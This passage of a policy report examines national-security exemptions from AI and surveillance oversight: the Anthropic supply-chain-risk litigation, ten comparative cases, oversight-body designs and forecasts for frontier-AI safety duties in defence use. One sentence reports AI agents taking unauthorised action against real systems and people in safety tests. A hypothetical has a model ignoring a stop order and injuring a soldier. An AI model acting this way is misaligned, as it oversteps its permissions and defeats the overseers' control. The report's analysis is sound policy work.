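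Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she found that Anthropic did not meet the 2018 act's definition of a supply-chain risk. (Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, omits the "not", evidently by mistake.) At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in the supplier could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). All three judges are Republican appointees, so the disagreement did not follow party lines.

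### Why the courts diverged

The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. A company that trains its model to refuse some tasks is a "person" and arguably "manipulates" how the product works, but it is hard to call the company an adversary. Even so, both definitions begin with sabotage and malicious functions, which suggests that "manipulate" means something similarly underhand. Otherwise a supplier could count as a security risk for designing any limit into a product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats.

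The judges were also reviewing different actions. Lin had to rule on the 27 February announcements, in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth attacked its "sanctimonious rhetoric". The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the section 4713 designation, where the contract dispute was more prominent.

The courts also focused on different dangers. Lin asked whether Anthropic might secretly interfere with Claude, while the D.C. majority was more concerned that Claude's built-in restrictions might stop it from working. That concern is reasonable but has little to do with the two disputed terms, which were only contract language and could not make a model stop working. The refusals described in Lin's judgment came from the ordinary commercial version, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, was using in 2025. Anthropic worked with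 the government and its partners to fix the problem.

If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", its models could still have refused tasks, and the risk of a malicious update would have remained. The government argued in San Francisco that Anthropic might alter a model to suit its moral views regardless of the contract's terms. That argument is hard to reconcile with the D.C. majority's view that the contract term was the reason for the designation.

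### The designation remains in force

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives. It also argues that Hegseth cited urgency in one sentence to skip the notice Congress required, and that the majority wrongly excused this as harmless. In August the same court ruled that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a technology company, notice before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

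By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case, and there was no report of a decision in early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to take it because the court has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The section 4713 designation stands until the court rules otherwise. Contractors cannot use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they can use it for other customers, and civilian agencies can use it too. The effect may be wider in practice, since lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that stopped out of caution would be following much the same ban that Hegseth had no power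 to impose.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither controls a company's usage policy. After the April order, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belonged to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Any lawful use" leaves the Constitution, statutes and the law of war in place and removes only the limits a company adds.

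There is also a practical argument against such limits. Phrases such as "mass surveillance" can be read in different ways, and a commander using models from several companies would have to keep track of each one's terms. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles cannot wait for a supplier's approval. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier's power to withhold critical technology or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

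Anthropic bases its case for limits first on what its product can do. A developer learns from training and testing where a model fails, much as an aircraft maker knows how much weight a wing can bear. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from understanding "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing military operations.

The other part of its answer is that the contract filled a gap in the law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each strike, and Congress has mostly asked for reports. Duffy, in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, describes Congress as "largely absent" from the dispute. The executive branch also decides first what counts as lawful, sometimes in secret, as it did with phone records under Section 215. A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" accepts such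 interpretations in advance, without seeing them.

Accountability is a good reason not to let a company approve or reject individual operations, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for declining to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left military decisions with elected officials and their appointees.

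### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Lin's judgment mentions the deal's terms only briefly, through a leaked memo from Amodei to his staff. In it, he called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei was not neutral, since he had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI.

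A safety layer that can block requests would give OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had through its contract terms. But it would also come closer to what worried the D.C. majority, a model that stops working when the military needs it. If the layer cannot block anything, Amodei's description is more plausible.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. The companies signed after Hegseth's January instruction, so they presumably accepted "any lawful use" in some form. Individual contracts may still contain technical safeguards or statements about intended uses. NSPM-11 now restricts suppliers further by barring them from disabling or modifying models without approval.

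Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court, and so did trade groups. One of those groups, CCIA, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

### Contracts as a substitute for public rules

The Pentagon's terms included Anthropic's limits for about two years, roughly as long as President Biden's framework for national security AI lasted. The Pentagon accepted the limits while it valued Claude more than it minded the restrictions. Anthropic had little bargaining power left once other companies were willing to supply similar models without those limits.

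Even while the limits applied, nobody outside the contract could enforce them. If an agency had wrongly included an American in a surveillance programme, that person could not have sued for breach of Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic could not check whether agencies were complying. The public also had no say in the terms. Anthropic chose which uses to prohibit, and it gave up most of its other restrictions in private negotiations.

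A supplier could not keep such limits against the Pentagon's wishes under either court's reasoning. Lin protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and to keep doing business elsewhere, but not its place as a military supplier. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a developer that insists on limits also risks losing customers among the Pentagon's contractors. That raises the financial risk of refusing for the next company, which may be smaller than Anthropic and less able to afford a lawsuit.

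Unlike a quiet concession, the refusal made the public aware that the Pentagon wanted these two uses left open, and it forced officials to defend their position in court. But only Congress can settle the question for every supplier. If it prohibited a use, every "any lawful use" clause would exclude that use.

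## What the cases share and which oversight designs have held up

In the Anthropic dispute, a company set the limits and a security agency wanted them removed. In the other nine cases, the law set the limits, and the question was how far security work was exempt from them. The table compares all ten, counting Britain's telecom directions and its data protection certificates separately.

| Case | Form of exemption | What widened it | Who could challenge it | Time to first correction | What remained |
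|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American wiretap law | Disclaimer in 1968, separate regime from 1978 | Secret legal readings, then new statutes | Defendants, companies and, after a leak, a phone customer | Nine years for bulk phone records | Section 702 collection, despite the law's expiry |
| British telecom directions | Ministerial power that overrode other duties | Ministers' use of general directions for bulk data | Anyone, through a tribunal, but the practice was secret | 17 years | Bulk collection with a judge's approval |
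| British data certificates | Ministerial certificate | Blanket wording; a 2025 law on shared police data | People directly affected | 15 months | Narrower certificates and non-committal replies |
| European data retention | Scope exclusion and derogation in one directive | Repeated findings of a serious threat | Campaigners and phone companies | Two to three years after national courts asked | General retention where a state can show a threat |
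| Transatlantic transfers | Security clause in the data deal | American surveillance law | Europeans, through regulators and courts | Over two years from the first complaint | The surveillance, and a third deal under appeal |
| Commercial spyware | Exemptions for state customers | Private sales to many governments | WhatsApp, with its own evidence | Over five years | An injunction under appeal; customers unaffected |
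| American national security systems | Definition that removes systems from civilian rules | Contractors' systems, classified networks, then AI | Congress, but nobody in court | Three years for the NSA's civilian role; none for AI | Internal rules that a president can replace |
| EU AI Act | Scope exclusion | Member states' amendments during drafting | Courts, though no case has tested it | None yet | The full exclusion, probably without models |
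| State frontier AI laws | Exclusion within the definition of risk | Late amendments in California | Courts, though no case has tested it | None yet | Most duties on developers |
| Anthropic's contract | No legal exemption; the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use" | An instruction covering all AI suppliers | The supplier | Six months, in one of two courts | One designation, and no limits from the supplier |

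### Patterns and exceptions

Governments usually widened an exemption first, and legislatures approved much of the result later. The American surveillance court secretly accepted a new meaning of "relevant", and British ministers used a general power over phone companies for bulk collection. With the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, by contrast, lawmakers enlarged the exemptions before passing the laws, in drafts that critics could read. That is more democratic, but it may make the exemptions harder to correct, because a court can reject an official's strained reading of a word more easily than an exclusion the legislature plainly chose.

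Secrecy caused most of the longest delays. The phone records programme ran for seven years before Edward Snowden's leak and for two years after it. British ministers used section 94 for bulk data for 17 years before the government admitted it, and the tribunal ruled against them less than a year later. Norman Baker could appeal quickly because MI5 had sent him a reply to appeal against. The main exception is WhatsApp, which had good evidence from the start but still waited more than five years for a ruling on liability.

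Correcting a practice seldom ended it. Britain still collects communications data in bulk, and France still orders general retention. The NSA's bulk phone records programme did end, after an oversight board found no concrete benefit from it. Parliament, however, kept bulk powers that a British review had found useful. Two examples cannot prove much, but they suggest a practice is easier to end when its defenders cannot show results.

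Challengers also did better against companies than against agencies. European judges ruled on American surveillance in cases about Facebook's data transfers, and NSO lost a case in which none of its customers were defendants. Legislatures can block such lawsuits, as Congress did in 2008 when it protected phone companies. The AI Act's national security exclusion also covers contractors.

### How often leaks came first

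Leaks or forced admissions prompted reform where the public had not known about a practice. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans, and the Senate set up the Church committee a month later. Later examples are the 2005 press reports on warrantless surveillance, Snowden's leaks in 2013, and the British government's admission of bulk collection after Privacy International sued. Snowden's leaks also led to Max Schrems's first complaint.

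Data retention laws and data protection certificates were public, so people could challenge them without a leak. Spyware cases depended only partly on leaks. Journalists' revelations prompted the European Parliament's inquiry, but WhatsApp detected the attacks on its users itself.

Routine oversight mostly improved compliance within programmes that people already knew about. For example, the surveillance court's demands for figures probably contributed to the fall in FBI searches for Americans. No standing overseer in the ten cases both revealed an unknown programme and ended it. However, this record is biased, because the public would probably never hear of an unlawful operation that an inspector quietly stopped.

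A leak does not determine what happens next, either. After the 2005 reports, Congress made much of the exposed surveillance lawful. Leakers also choose what to disclose, and may expose legitimate operations along with unlawful ones. But publicity can force officials to release information they had no strong reason to hide. In January 2026, NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (Brumfiel, 2026) revealed that the Energy Department had shared new rules with the companies it regulates but not with the public. The department published them a month later.

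### Five tests of an oversight design

An overseer of secret work needs access to the secrets, the power to issue orders an agency must follow, and independence from the executive. It should also hear an opposing side, and it has to survive when politicians turn against it. By these tests, judges with binding powers have held up best and advisory bodies within the executive worst.

| Design | Access to secrets | Power to bind | Independence | Opposing side | Under political pressure |
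|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret court (US surveillance court) | What the government submits | Yes | Strong; judges have life tenure | Sometimes, since 2015 | Still working |
| Judicial approval of warrants (British double lock) | What the agency submits, plus inspections | Yes | Fairly strong; the prime minister appoints commissioners | No | Survived, with lighter checks on some data |
| Complaint tribunal (Investigatory Powers Tribunal) | Yes | Yes | Strong | Yes, with limits on secret evidence | Survived |
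| Advisory board (US privacy board) | Yes | No | Weak in practice | Can consult critics | Lost its quorum |
| Parliamentary committee | Varies widely | Only through legislation or budgets | Depends on the majority | Can call critics | Varies with elections |
| Inspector general | Usually | No | Limited; the president can dismiss many of them | Can interview complainants | Many dismissed in 2025 |
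| Sunset clause | None needed | Ends a power unless lawmakers renew it | In the legislature's hands | Through public debate | Lapse did not stop collection |
| Foreign market pressure | None | Binds companies, not agencies | Complete | Yes, in foreign courts | Survived two failed data deals |

Overseers often have less access than it appears. British commissioners could send inspectors into MI5, but for years they did not know that it was mishandling data. An overseer that cannot search an agency's systems depends heavily on the agency's honesty.

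Hearing an opposing side matters most when the meaning of a law is disputed. The surveillance court accepted the government's reading of "relevant" after hearing only the government, while an appeals court that heard the American Civil Liberties Union rejected it. Britain's tribunal comes closest to passing all five tests because it hears complainants and has its own lawyer to examine the secret evidence. But a good design does not guarantee strong remedies. The tribunal allowed bulk collection to continue and refused to quash MI5's warrants.

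American presidents have found it easy to weaken oversight bodies within the executive branch. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later held that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Trump also removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that January, and the board has held up only in the sense that it still exists.

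Inspectors general have kept publishing criticism. In August 2026, one found that the NSA's confidentiality agreements failed to set out employees' whistleblower rights (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). Staff who do not know about the official oversight channels may stay silent or turn to the press.

Legislative committees have produced both the best and the weakest results. The Church committee obtained secret files and helped bring about a new law, while the European Parliament's spyware inquiry could not compel governments to answer. Expiry dates gave Congress influence over the FBI, but collection under Section 702 continued after the section expired.

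A US president can't dismiss European judges, so foreign market pressure is hard for a president to remove. But it protects Europeans better than Americans and works only on companies that want European customers. It would have little effect on an AI developer that sold only to the Pentagon.

### Approval and review in the Netherlands, Germany and Canada

The Dutch intelligence law of 2017 assigns approval and review to separate bodies. A minister authorises intrusive operations such as hacking, and the TIB, a committee of three members, mostly former judges, decides whether each authorisation is lawful. If the TIB rules it unlawful, the agency cannot go ahead. An older committee, the CTIVD, inspects the agencies' work and handles complaints. In 2022 it upheld a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and ordered the agencies to delete five bulk datasets.

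The agencies objected that prior approval was too slow against foreign hackers, who can switch servers within hours. A temporary law, in force since July 2024, moved some checks on such operations from the TIB to the CTIVD, which can order the agencies to stop an ongoing operation. The law also let agencies keep bulk datasets for longer and let ministers appeal against both bodies' binding decisions. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 over the plans. The Dutch system therefore survived in a changed form, in which the TIB has less control but an oversight body can still stop the agencies.

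Germany's system has a firmer legal basis. In May 2020 its Constitutional Court ruled, in a case brought by journalists and Reporters Without Borders, that the constitution's protection of private communications also covers foreigners abroad, whom the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect. The court required independent, court-like oversight of the foreign intelligence service's surveillance.

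Parliament responded by creating the Independent Control Council, which began work in 2022. Six current or former senior judges review important surveillance measures, normally in advance, and their decisions are binding. A separate branch inspects how the service operates. The judges serve 12-year terms, so a new government cannot quickly replace them, and Parliament could not abolish the council without creating an equivalent. But the council works in secret and does not hear from the people under surveillance. It also has a much shorter record than the American surveillance court.

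In Canada, the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine security work in any federal department. Its founding law gives it access to everything except Cabinet confidences, and ministers cannot edit its findings, but it cannot order an agency to stop. NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists nine completed reviews and 45 recommendations. It also describes routine inconsistencies in what departments disclose, some "institutional resistance" to NSIRA's right of access, and "mixed results" from complaints to ministers.

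A separate intelligence commissioner makes the binding decisions, approving or rejecting certain activities in advance. The commissioner issued a record 14 decisions in 2025 (rdnewsnow, *Federal intelligence commissioner issued record number of decisions last year*, 2026). Because the commissioner handles approvals, NSIRA can criticise an operation without having approved it. In Britain one office both approves and reviews operations, so its inspectors may find fault with work that its own judges allowed.

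### The American nuclear safety board

The US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a closer comparison for AI testing than the other bodies because it oversees technical safety, while they mostly protect privacy and check that surveillance is lawful. It covers sites where the Energy Department makes and maintains nuclear weapons. These sites generally do not need a licence from the civilian nuclear regulator. Until the late 1980s the department and its predecessors made their own rules and policed themselves, according to ProPublica.

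Here too, reform came after problems were exposed. Congress created the board in 1988, after the Chernobyl disaster and reports of widespread contamination at a weapons plant in Colorado. The Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026) credits the board's creation to pressure from workers and residents and to "dramatic revelations" of reckless operations.

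The board's five seats are for nuclear safety experts whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. Its staff of about 110 covers roughly 100 facilities at ten sites, with resident inspectors at five of them. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) explains that the board cannot make rules or impose penalties. Instead, it publishes recommendations, and the Energy Secretary must answer in writing. ProPublica reported that the Energy Department accepted every recommendation in the board's first two decades.

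*Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, an Energy Department presentation (Sosson, 2026), lists naval reactors and the transport of nuclear explosives as exclusions from the board's authority. The board also has no role in the safety of the weapons themselves, although it oversees the plants where workers assemble and dismantle them.

In May 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to information and staff, arguing that it would save money and make work more efficient. Sean Sullivan, a former chairman who had proposed abolishing the board as redundant, told ProPublica that people might draw inaccurate conclusions if "the public gets everything". That concern supports controlling publication, but not keeping information from inspectors with security clearance.

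GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that some of the Department of Energy's restrictions on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board had no basis in the board's statute. Congress had already strengthened the board's right of access in December 2019, and the department replaced its order six months later. The two agencies signed an agreement in 2022. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE green-lighted DNFSB access to nuclear sites in first half of 2022* (2022) reported that the department refused none of the board's requests in 2021 or early 2022. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) also had no refusals to report for the first half of 2025.

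The dispute returned in March 2026, when two senior officials sent a memo telling field offices to withhold draft safety standards and refer doubtful requests to headquarters. They noted that the board is only an adviser, that the department is responsible for safety, and that field staff had complained of requests beyond the board's powers. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied by citing its statutory right to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The officials had also quoted the statute's exclusion for weapons safety but left out the next sentence, which entitles the board to weapons information it needs for its work. The board has the better argument on the wording of the law.

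By July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) had counted eight explicit refusals in six months. It told Congress that its access problems were "the most significant in its history". For example, it could not complete a review of the equipment at the Pantex plant in Texas that protects nuclear explosives from stray electrical energy. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site in late November.

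The board has also lacked its three-member quorum since January 2025. By August 2026 only one member remained, according to the *Seattle Times*, quoted in SRS Watch's *DOE’s Illegal Attacks Against DNFSB Safety Oversight Board* (2026). GAO had warned that without a quorum the board could not hold hearings or issue formal recommendations, its main power, though technical staff would keep working. Congress's quick repair in 2019 worked for several years, but it depended on the department's cooperation and on presidents filling vacancies.

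For decades, the board's cleared inspectors examined secret weapons work, and the board published reports that the public could read. That record still weakens the claim that outsiders cannot safely inspect such work, but the board's present condition shows the risk of relying on advice alone.

### Deeks on checking secret AI

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI will make all of these overseers' jobs harder. In a podcast about the book, also titled *The Double Black Box*, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) describe government secrecy as the outer box and an AI system whose reasoning people cannot readily follow as the inner one. So even an overseer with full access to the files might be unable to explain why a system chose a target.

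*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of the book, gives practical examples. Government lawyers may struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. Congress may not know that an important intelligence report relied on AI, or what caused an AI weapon to fail, so it may not know which incidents to investigate.

Deeks's main remedy is a statute for high-risk uses of AI. It would prohibit AI in nuclear command and control and require reports to Congress like those for covert action, meaning secret operations the government does not intend to acknowledge. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that Deeks also proposes requiring the president to approve high-risk uses personally. Such procedures are useful because lawmakers can agree on who must approve a use even when they disagree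 about whether to allow it.

Patel, of the Brennan Center, supports more reporting but doubts that the covert action model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that a president can approve and Congress can examine. A battlefield AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results, so lawmakers would have to decide which results to hear about, and they may lack the expertise to judge them.

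A board could supply that expertise. Deeks suggests one modelled on the privacy board, as did the two critics at Just Security in 2023. But the privacy board and the nuclear safety board both lost their quorums in January 2025. To help a new board avoid the same problem, Congress could place it outside the executive branch, like the Government Accountability Office, or let its staff continue inspecting and publishing when seats are empty, though neither option would give it power to stop an agency.

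Deeks also looks to allies, states and technology companies as checks on the government, because they sometimes know what it is doing and can influence it. Patel thought companies were unlikely to restrain security agencies, and Anthropic's failed attempt in 2026 supports that view. Deeks expects Congress to keep taking small steps unless a major crisis forces a larger change.

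## Which frontier AI safety duties would survive in defence and intelligence use?

The ten cases suggest that a duty is most likely to survive when a private company can carry it out without knowing or revealing what a security agency is doing. Testing before release meets that condition, but reporting malfunctions on a classified network does not.

The percentages in the table are this reference's own rough forecasts, to the end of 2028, for frontier models that American or European defence and intelligence agencies use. A duty survives openly if a law still requires it and people outside government can check at least part of the result. It continues in secret if a law or official order still requires it but only officials and cleared contractors see the result. It falls away if nothing binding requires it for that use.

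| Duty | Who bears it | Exemption that affects it | Closest precedent | Open / secret / gone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Developer | State exclusion for lawful federal activity; perhaps the AI Act's defence exclusion | Phone companies under EU privacy law | 70 / 20 / 10 |
| Published safety framework | Developer | National security redactions | British data protection certificates | 75 / 10 / 15 |
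| Security of model weights | Developer, and any agency holding a copy | Separate rules for national security systems | American computer security law since 1987 | 40 / 55 / 5 |
| Incident reporting | Developer, if it learns of the incident | California's federal contract clause; state secrecy in the EU | MI5's mishandling of data | 10 / 55 / 35 |
| Whistleblower protection | Developer, as employer | The same contract clause; secrecy law | The NSA's confidentiality agreements | 25 / 50 / 25 |
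| Outside testing | Developer, then the agency | Classification of tests and results | The nuclear safety board | 15 / 60 / 25 |
| Limits on use | Agency; the supplier only by contract | The AI Act's exclusion; the American exemption for national security systems | Anthropic's contract | 15 / 50 / 35 |

### Duties a developer can meet alone

The EU's Court of Justice ruled that privacy duties still bind phone companies when an intelligence service wants their records. The duty to assess a model's risks before release is similar, because it binds the developer regardless of who later buys the model. A developer with one commercial model would have to assess it for civilian customers anyway. In the United States, the main threat to this duty is that Congress could override state AI laws without replacing them. Congress left such a measure out of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 even though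 President Trump supported it, MeriTalk reported.

But the assessment covers only some of the dangers. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that policymakers have concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and neglected surveillance and targeting, for which armies already use AI. The state laws largely share this focus, and they leave the Army to test for itself whether its lawful use of a model might hit the wrong building. This duty could therefore offer little protection in military use even if every developer complied with it.

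A safety framework covers all of a developer's frontier models, so a military contract is little reason not to publish one. The developer is more likely to redact the passages on military versions of those models. Norman Baker overturned a blanket national security certificate because a tribunal could ask the minister for reasons, but developers approve their own redactions and nobody routinely reviews them.

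Security agencies themselves want developers to protect model weights. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to offer willing companies threat intelligence, joint attack simulations, and help vetting staff and guarding data centres. Congress has also ordered a Pentagon-wide policy on the secure use of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Passes FY26 Defense Policy Bill*. In the United States, an agency's own copies of the weights stay under the security rules for national security systems, although the officials in charge publish less than their civilian counterparts.

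### Duties that depend on what the agency reveals

Incident reporting is the duty least likely to survive openly. MI5 withheld information about its data-handling problems from the commissioners approving its warrants, and an AI developer has far less access to a military customer than those commissioners had to MI5.

Congress may create a substitute inside the Pentagon. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May 2026, would set up a programme to report, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The Senate committee's bill would create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association. Including near misses would be stricter than civilian law, since Schwab and colleagues cite research that found no duty to report them in either SB 53 or the EU AI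 Act.

The House committee's summary does not mention telling developers about faults, although a developer may be the only party able to fix the same fault in a copy used by a hospital. Both provisions could also disappear in the final negotiations. NSPM-11's public text would not fill the gap, because it defines "AI incident response" but never uses the term in an instruction.

Whistleblowers at AI companies would keep some protection. Federal law bars retaliation against defence contractors' employees who tell an inspector general or Congress about a substantial danger to public safety. However, these channels help only employees who know about them, and the NSA's confidentiality agreements failed to explain them. An engineer who instead reported a classified failure to California could face prosecution regardless of SB 53.

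The duty on outside testing is already weak, because SB 53 requires developers only to disclose what role outside evaluators played. Government testers will probably replace independent ones in defence work. NSPM-11 orders standard test methods "at appropriate classification levels" and includes plans for a test range, if Congress funds it.

Testers inside the government can still be independent of the unit that wants the system. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking that AI works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Agencies also said they struggled to find technical experts to judge suppliers' proposals, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The nuclear safety board's experience shows that outsiders with security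 clearances can inspect secret work, but also that a department can obstruct them.

### Limits on use

A supplier has perhaps a 10 per cent chance of keeping a contractual limit that the Pentagon wants removed. Most of the remaining limits will probably be internal policies, which a president can replace, as Trump replaced the 2024 framework.

Nuclear launch is the most likely exception. The Senate bill would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", and some ban of this kind has roughly an even chance of becoming law by the end of 2028. It would change little for commanders, since US policy already reserves that decision for people. The bill would not ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, but Senator Kirsten Gillibrand has proposed that ban separately.

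The Senate bill also requires design features that would make other limits easier to enforce. Operators must be able to supervise and stop a system, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The bill is less specific than rival Democratic proposals about domestic surveillance, one of the two uses Anthropic refused to allow. The new Democratic majority may want more, but it would need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

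### One model under three sets of laws

Suppose an American company trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, above both the EU and US state thresholds, and sells it to the public in Europe and the United States. The Pentagon then runs an unchanged copy on a classified network. Later the company retrains the model on military data for an EU country's defence ministry, and nobody else can buy that version.

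| Version | EU law | California and New York law | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold to the public | All duties on models with systemic risk | Framework, model report and incident reports; whistleblower protection in California | Voluntary testing, with export controls in reserve |
| Unchanged, at the Pentagon | Model duties continue because the company also sells the model in the EU | No new model report; incident duties continue, unless a federal contract blocks them in California | Pentagon testing; no changes without government approval |
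| Retrained for the ministry | Disputed | Apparently covered, with a new report if the changes are substantial | No safety duty, but possibly an export licence |

If the Pentagon runs an unchanged copy of a public model, it benefits from civilian law, because the tests that the EU and US states require cover the same weights. But the company could fix a security flaw in the public version immediately, while NSPM-11 would require official approval before the company could fix the Pentagon's copy.

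The retrained version has the least certain legal position. If it ignored an order to stop during an exercise and injured a soldier, and the ministry told the company, the company could argue in Brussels that the AI Act does not cover a model made only for an army. The ministry could also invoke its treaty right to withhold security information.

California's exemptions would not help the company, because they cover the lawful activity of the US federal government and contracts with US federal bodies, and this customer is a European ministry. The clearest duty to report the European soldier's injury could come from California and New York. The company would apparently have 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services and 72 hours to report it in New York.

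If the Pentagon had commissioned the retraining, its contract might have blocked the report to California. If the ministry's own engineers had retrained the model, the company would probably have had no new version to assess. A government could therefore avoid these duties by doing the retraining itself, much as an intelligence service can avoid EU privacy law by tapping a cable with its own equipment.

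### Reasons why AI may follow a different path

Agencies built many of their earlier surveillance tools themselves, but private companies build the frontier models. The Atlantic Council calls defence exemptions "porous" because rules for these companies' general-purpose models also affect exempt customers. In a paper sponsored by the AI company PrimerAI, it mainly treats this as a risk, but it also advises armed forces to save money by adopting civilian risk-assessment and assurance tools and aligning their technical standards with civilian ones. Some civilian practices could therefore survive in military use even if no law requires them.

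How much of a safety duty carries over to defence and intelligence use depends on whether it changes the model or only the paperwork. Schwab and colleagues describe two views on this. One is that a developer can sell an identical model everywhere and supply full documentation only where the law demands it. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that separate versions for each market would cost too much. Both views can be right about different duties. If a developer trains its model not to help with nerve agents, a copy on a classified network keeps that training, but an incident report or a published framework doesn't change how that copy behaves.

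Armed forces also have their own reasons to want careful testing. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) explains that AI often performs much worse outside the conditions of its training and testing. A weapon validated only in temperate Europe, for example, may fail in the tropics. Commanders want to find such failures before combat, but they want reliability more than outside scrutiny or limits on use, so this is mainly a reason to expect testing in secret.

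Secrecy makes it harder to discover the same failures. Millions of people use a public model and complain when it goes wrong, while a targeting system may have a few dozen users who are not allowed to discuss it. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. If a similar test on a classified range produced the same behaviour, other developers might never hear of it.

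Governments can also change a supplier's terms quickly, as the Pentagon did when it demanded "any lawful use". Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon told its buyers how to apply Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Governments could use the same power for safety, since a contract can require tests as easily as it can remove limits. But suppliers may find the government's demands hard to reconcile. *Harden It or Ship It?*, by the law firm Ward & Berry, finds "competing instruction[s]" in the June order on cybersecurity and NSPM-11, which Trump signed three days apart.

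Versions built only for security customers would undermine the forecast most. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest that armies may need to separate their AI from commercial models, because adversaries can study the public version for weaknesses and extract personal data from it. This security argument is serious, but separation would also take military AI outside the laws that now bind commercial developers. A small model built for one military task might not even reach the computing thresholds.

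For now, the incentives to use shared models look stronger. NSPM-11 allows customised models where commercial ones are unsuitable, but directs agencies to close the gap between what the public can use and what their staff can use. A separate version would need updating each time the developer releases a better model. If security-only versions became normal, the chance that risk assessment survives openly would fall from 70 per cent to perhaps 40.

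### Drafting choices and what they would cost

The precedents support placing a duty on the developer at training or first release, whoever the customer is, and naming models as well as systems in the law. This would settle the dispute over the ministry's version. The drawback for agencies is that a regulator would learn that a secret model exists. The Atlantic Council raises a similar concern about public registers, which could show hostile states which commercial models secret tools are built on. A classified filing to a few cleared officials would reduce that risk, though each additional reader would increase the chance of a leak.

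Where an agency needs relief from a duty, a time-limited derogation has worked better than a scope exclusion, because a court can review whether the relief is necessary. The drawbacks are that agencies would have to record their reasons and a judge might misjudge an operation. In an emergency, the law could let agencies act first and justify the action within days, as the European Media Freedom Act does for spyware. France's repeated renewals of general data retention suggest that the law should also require stronger evidence for each renewal.

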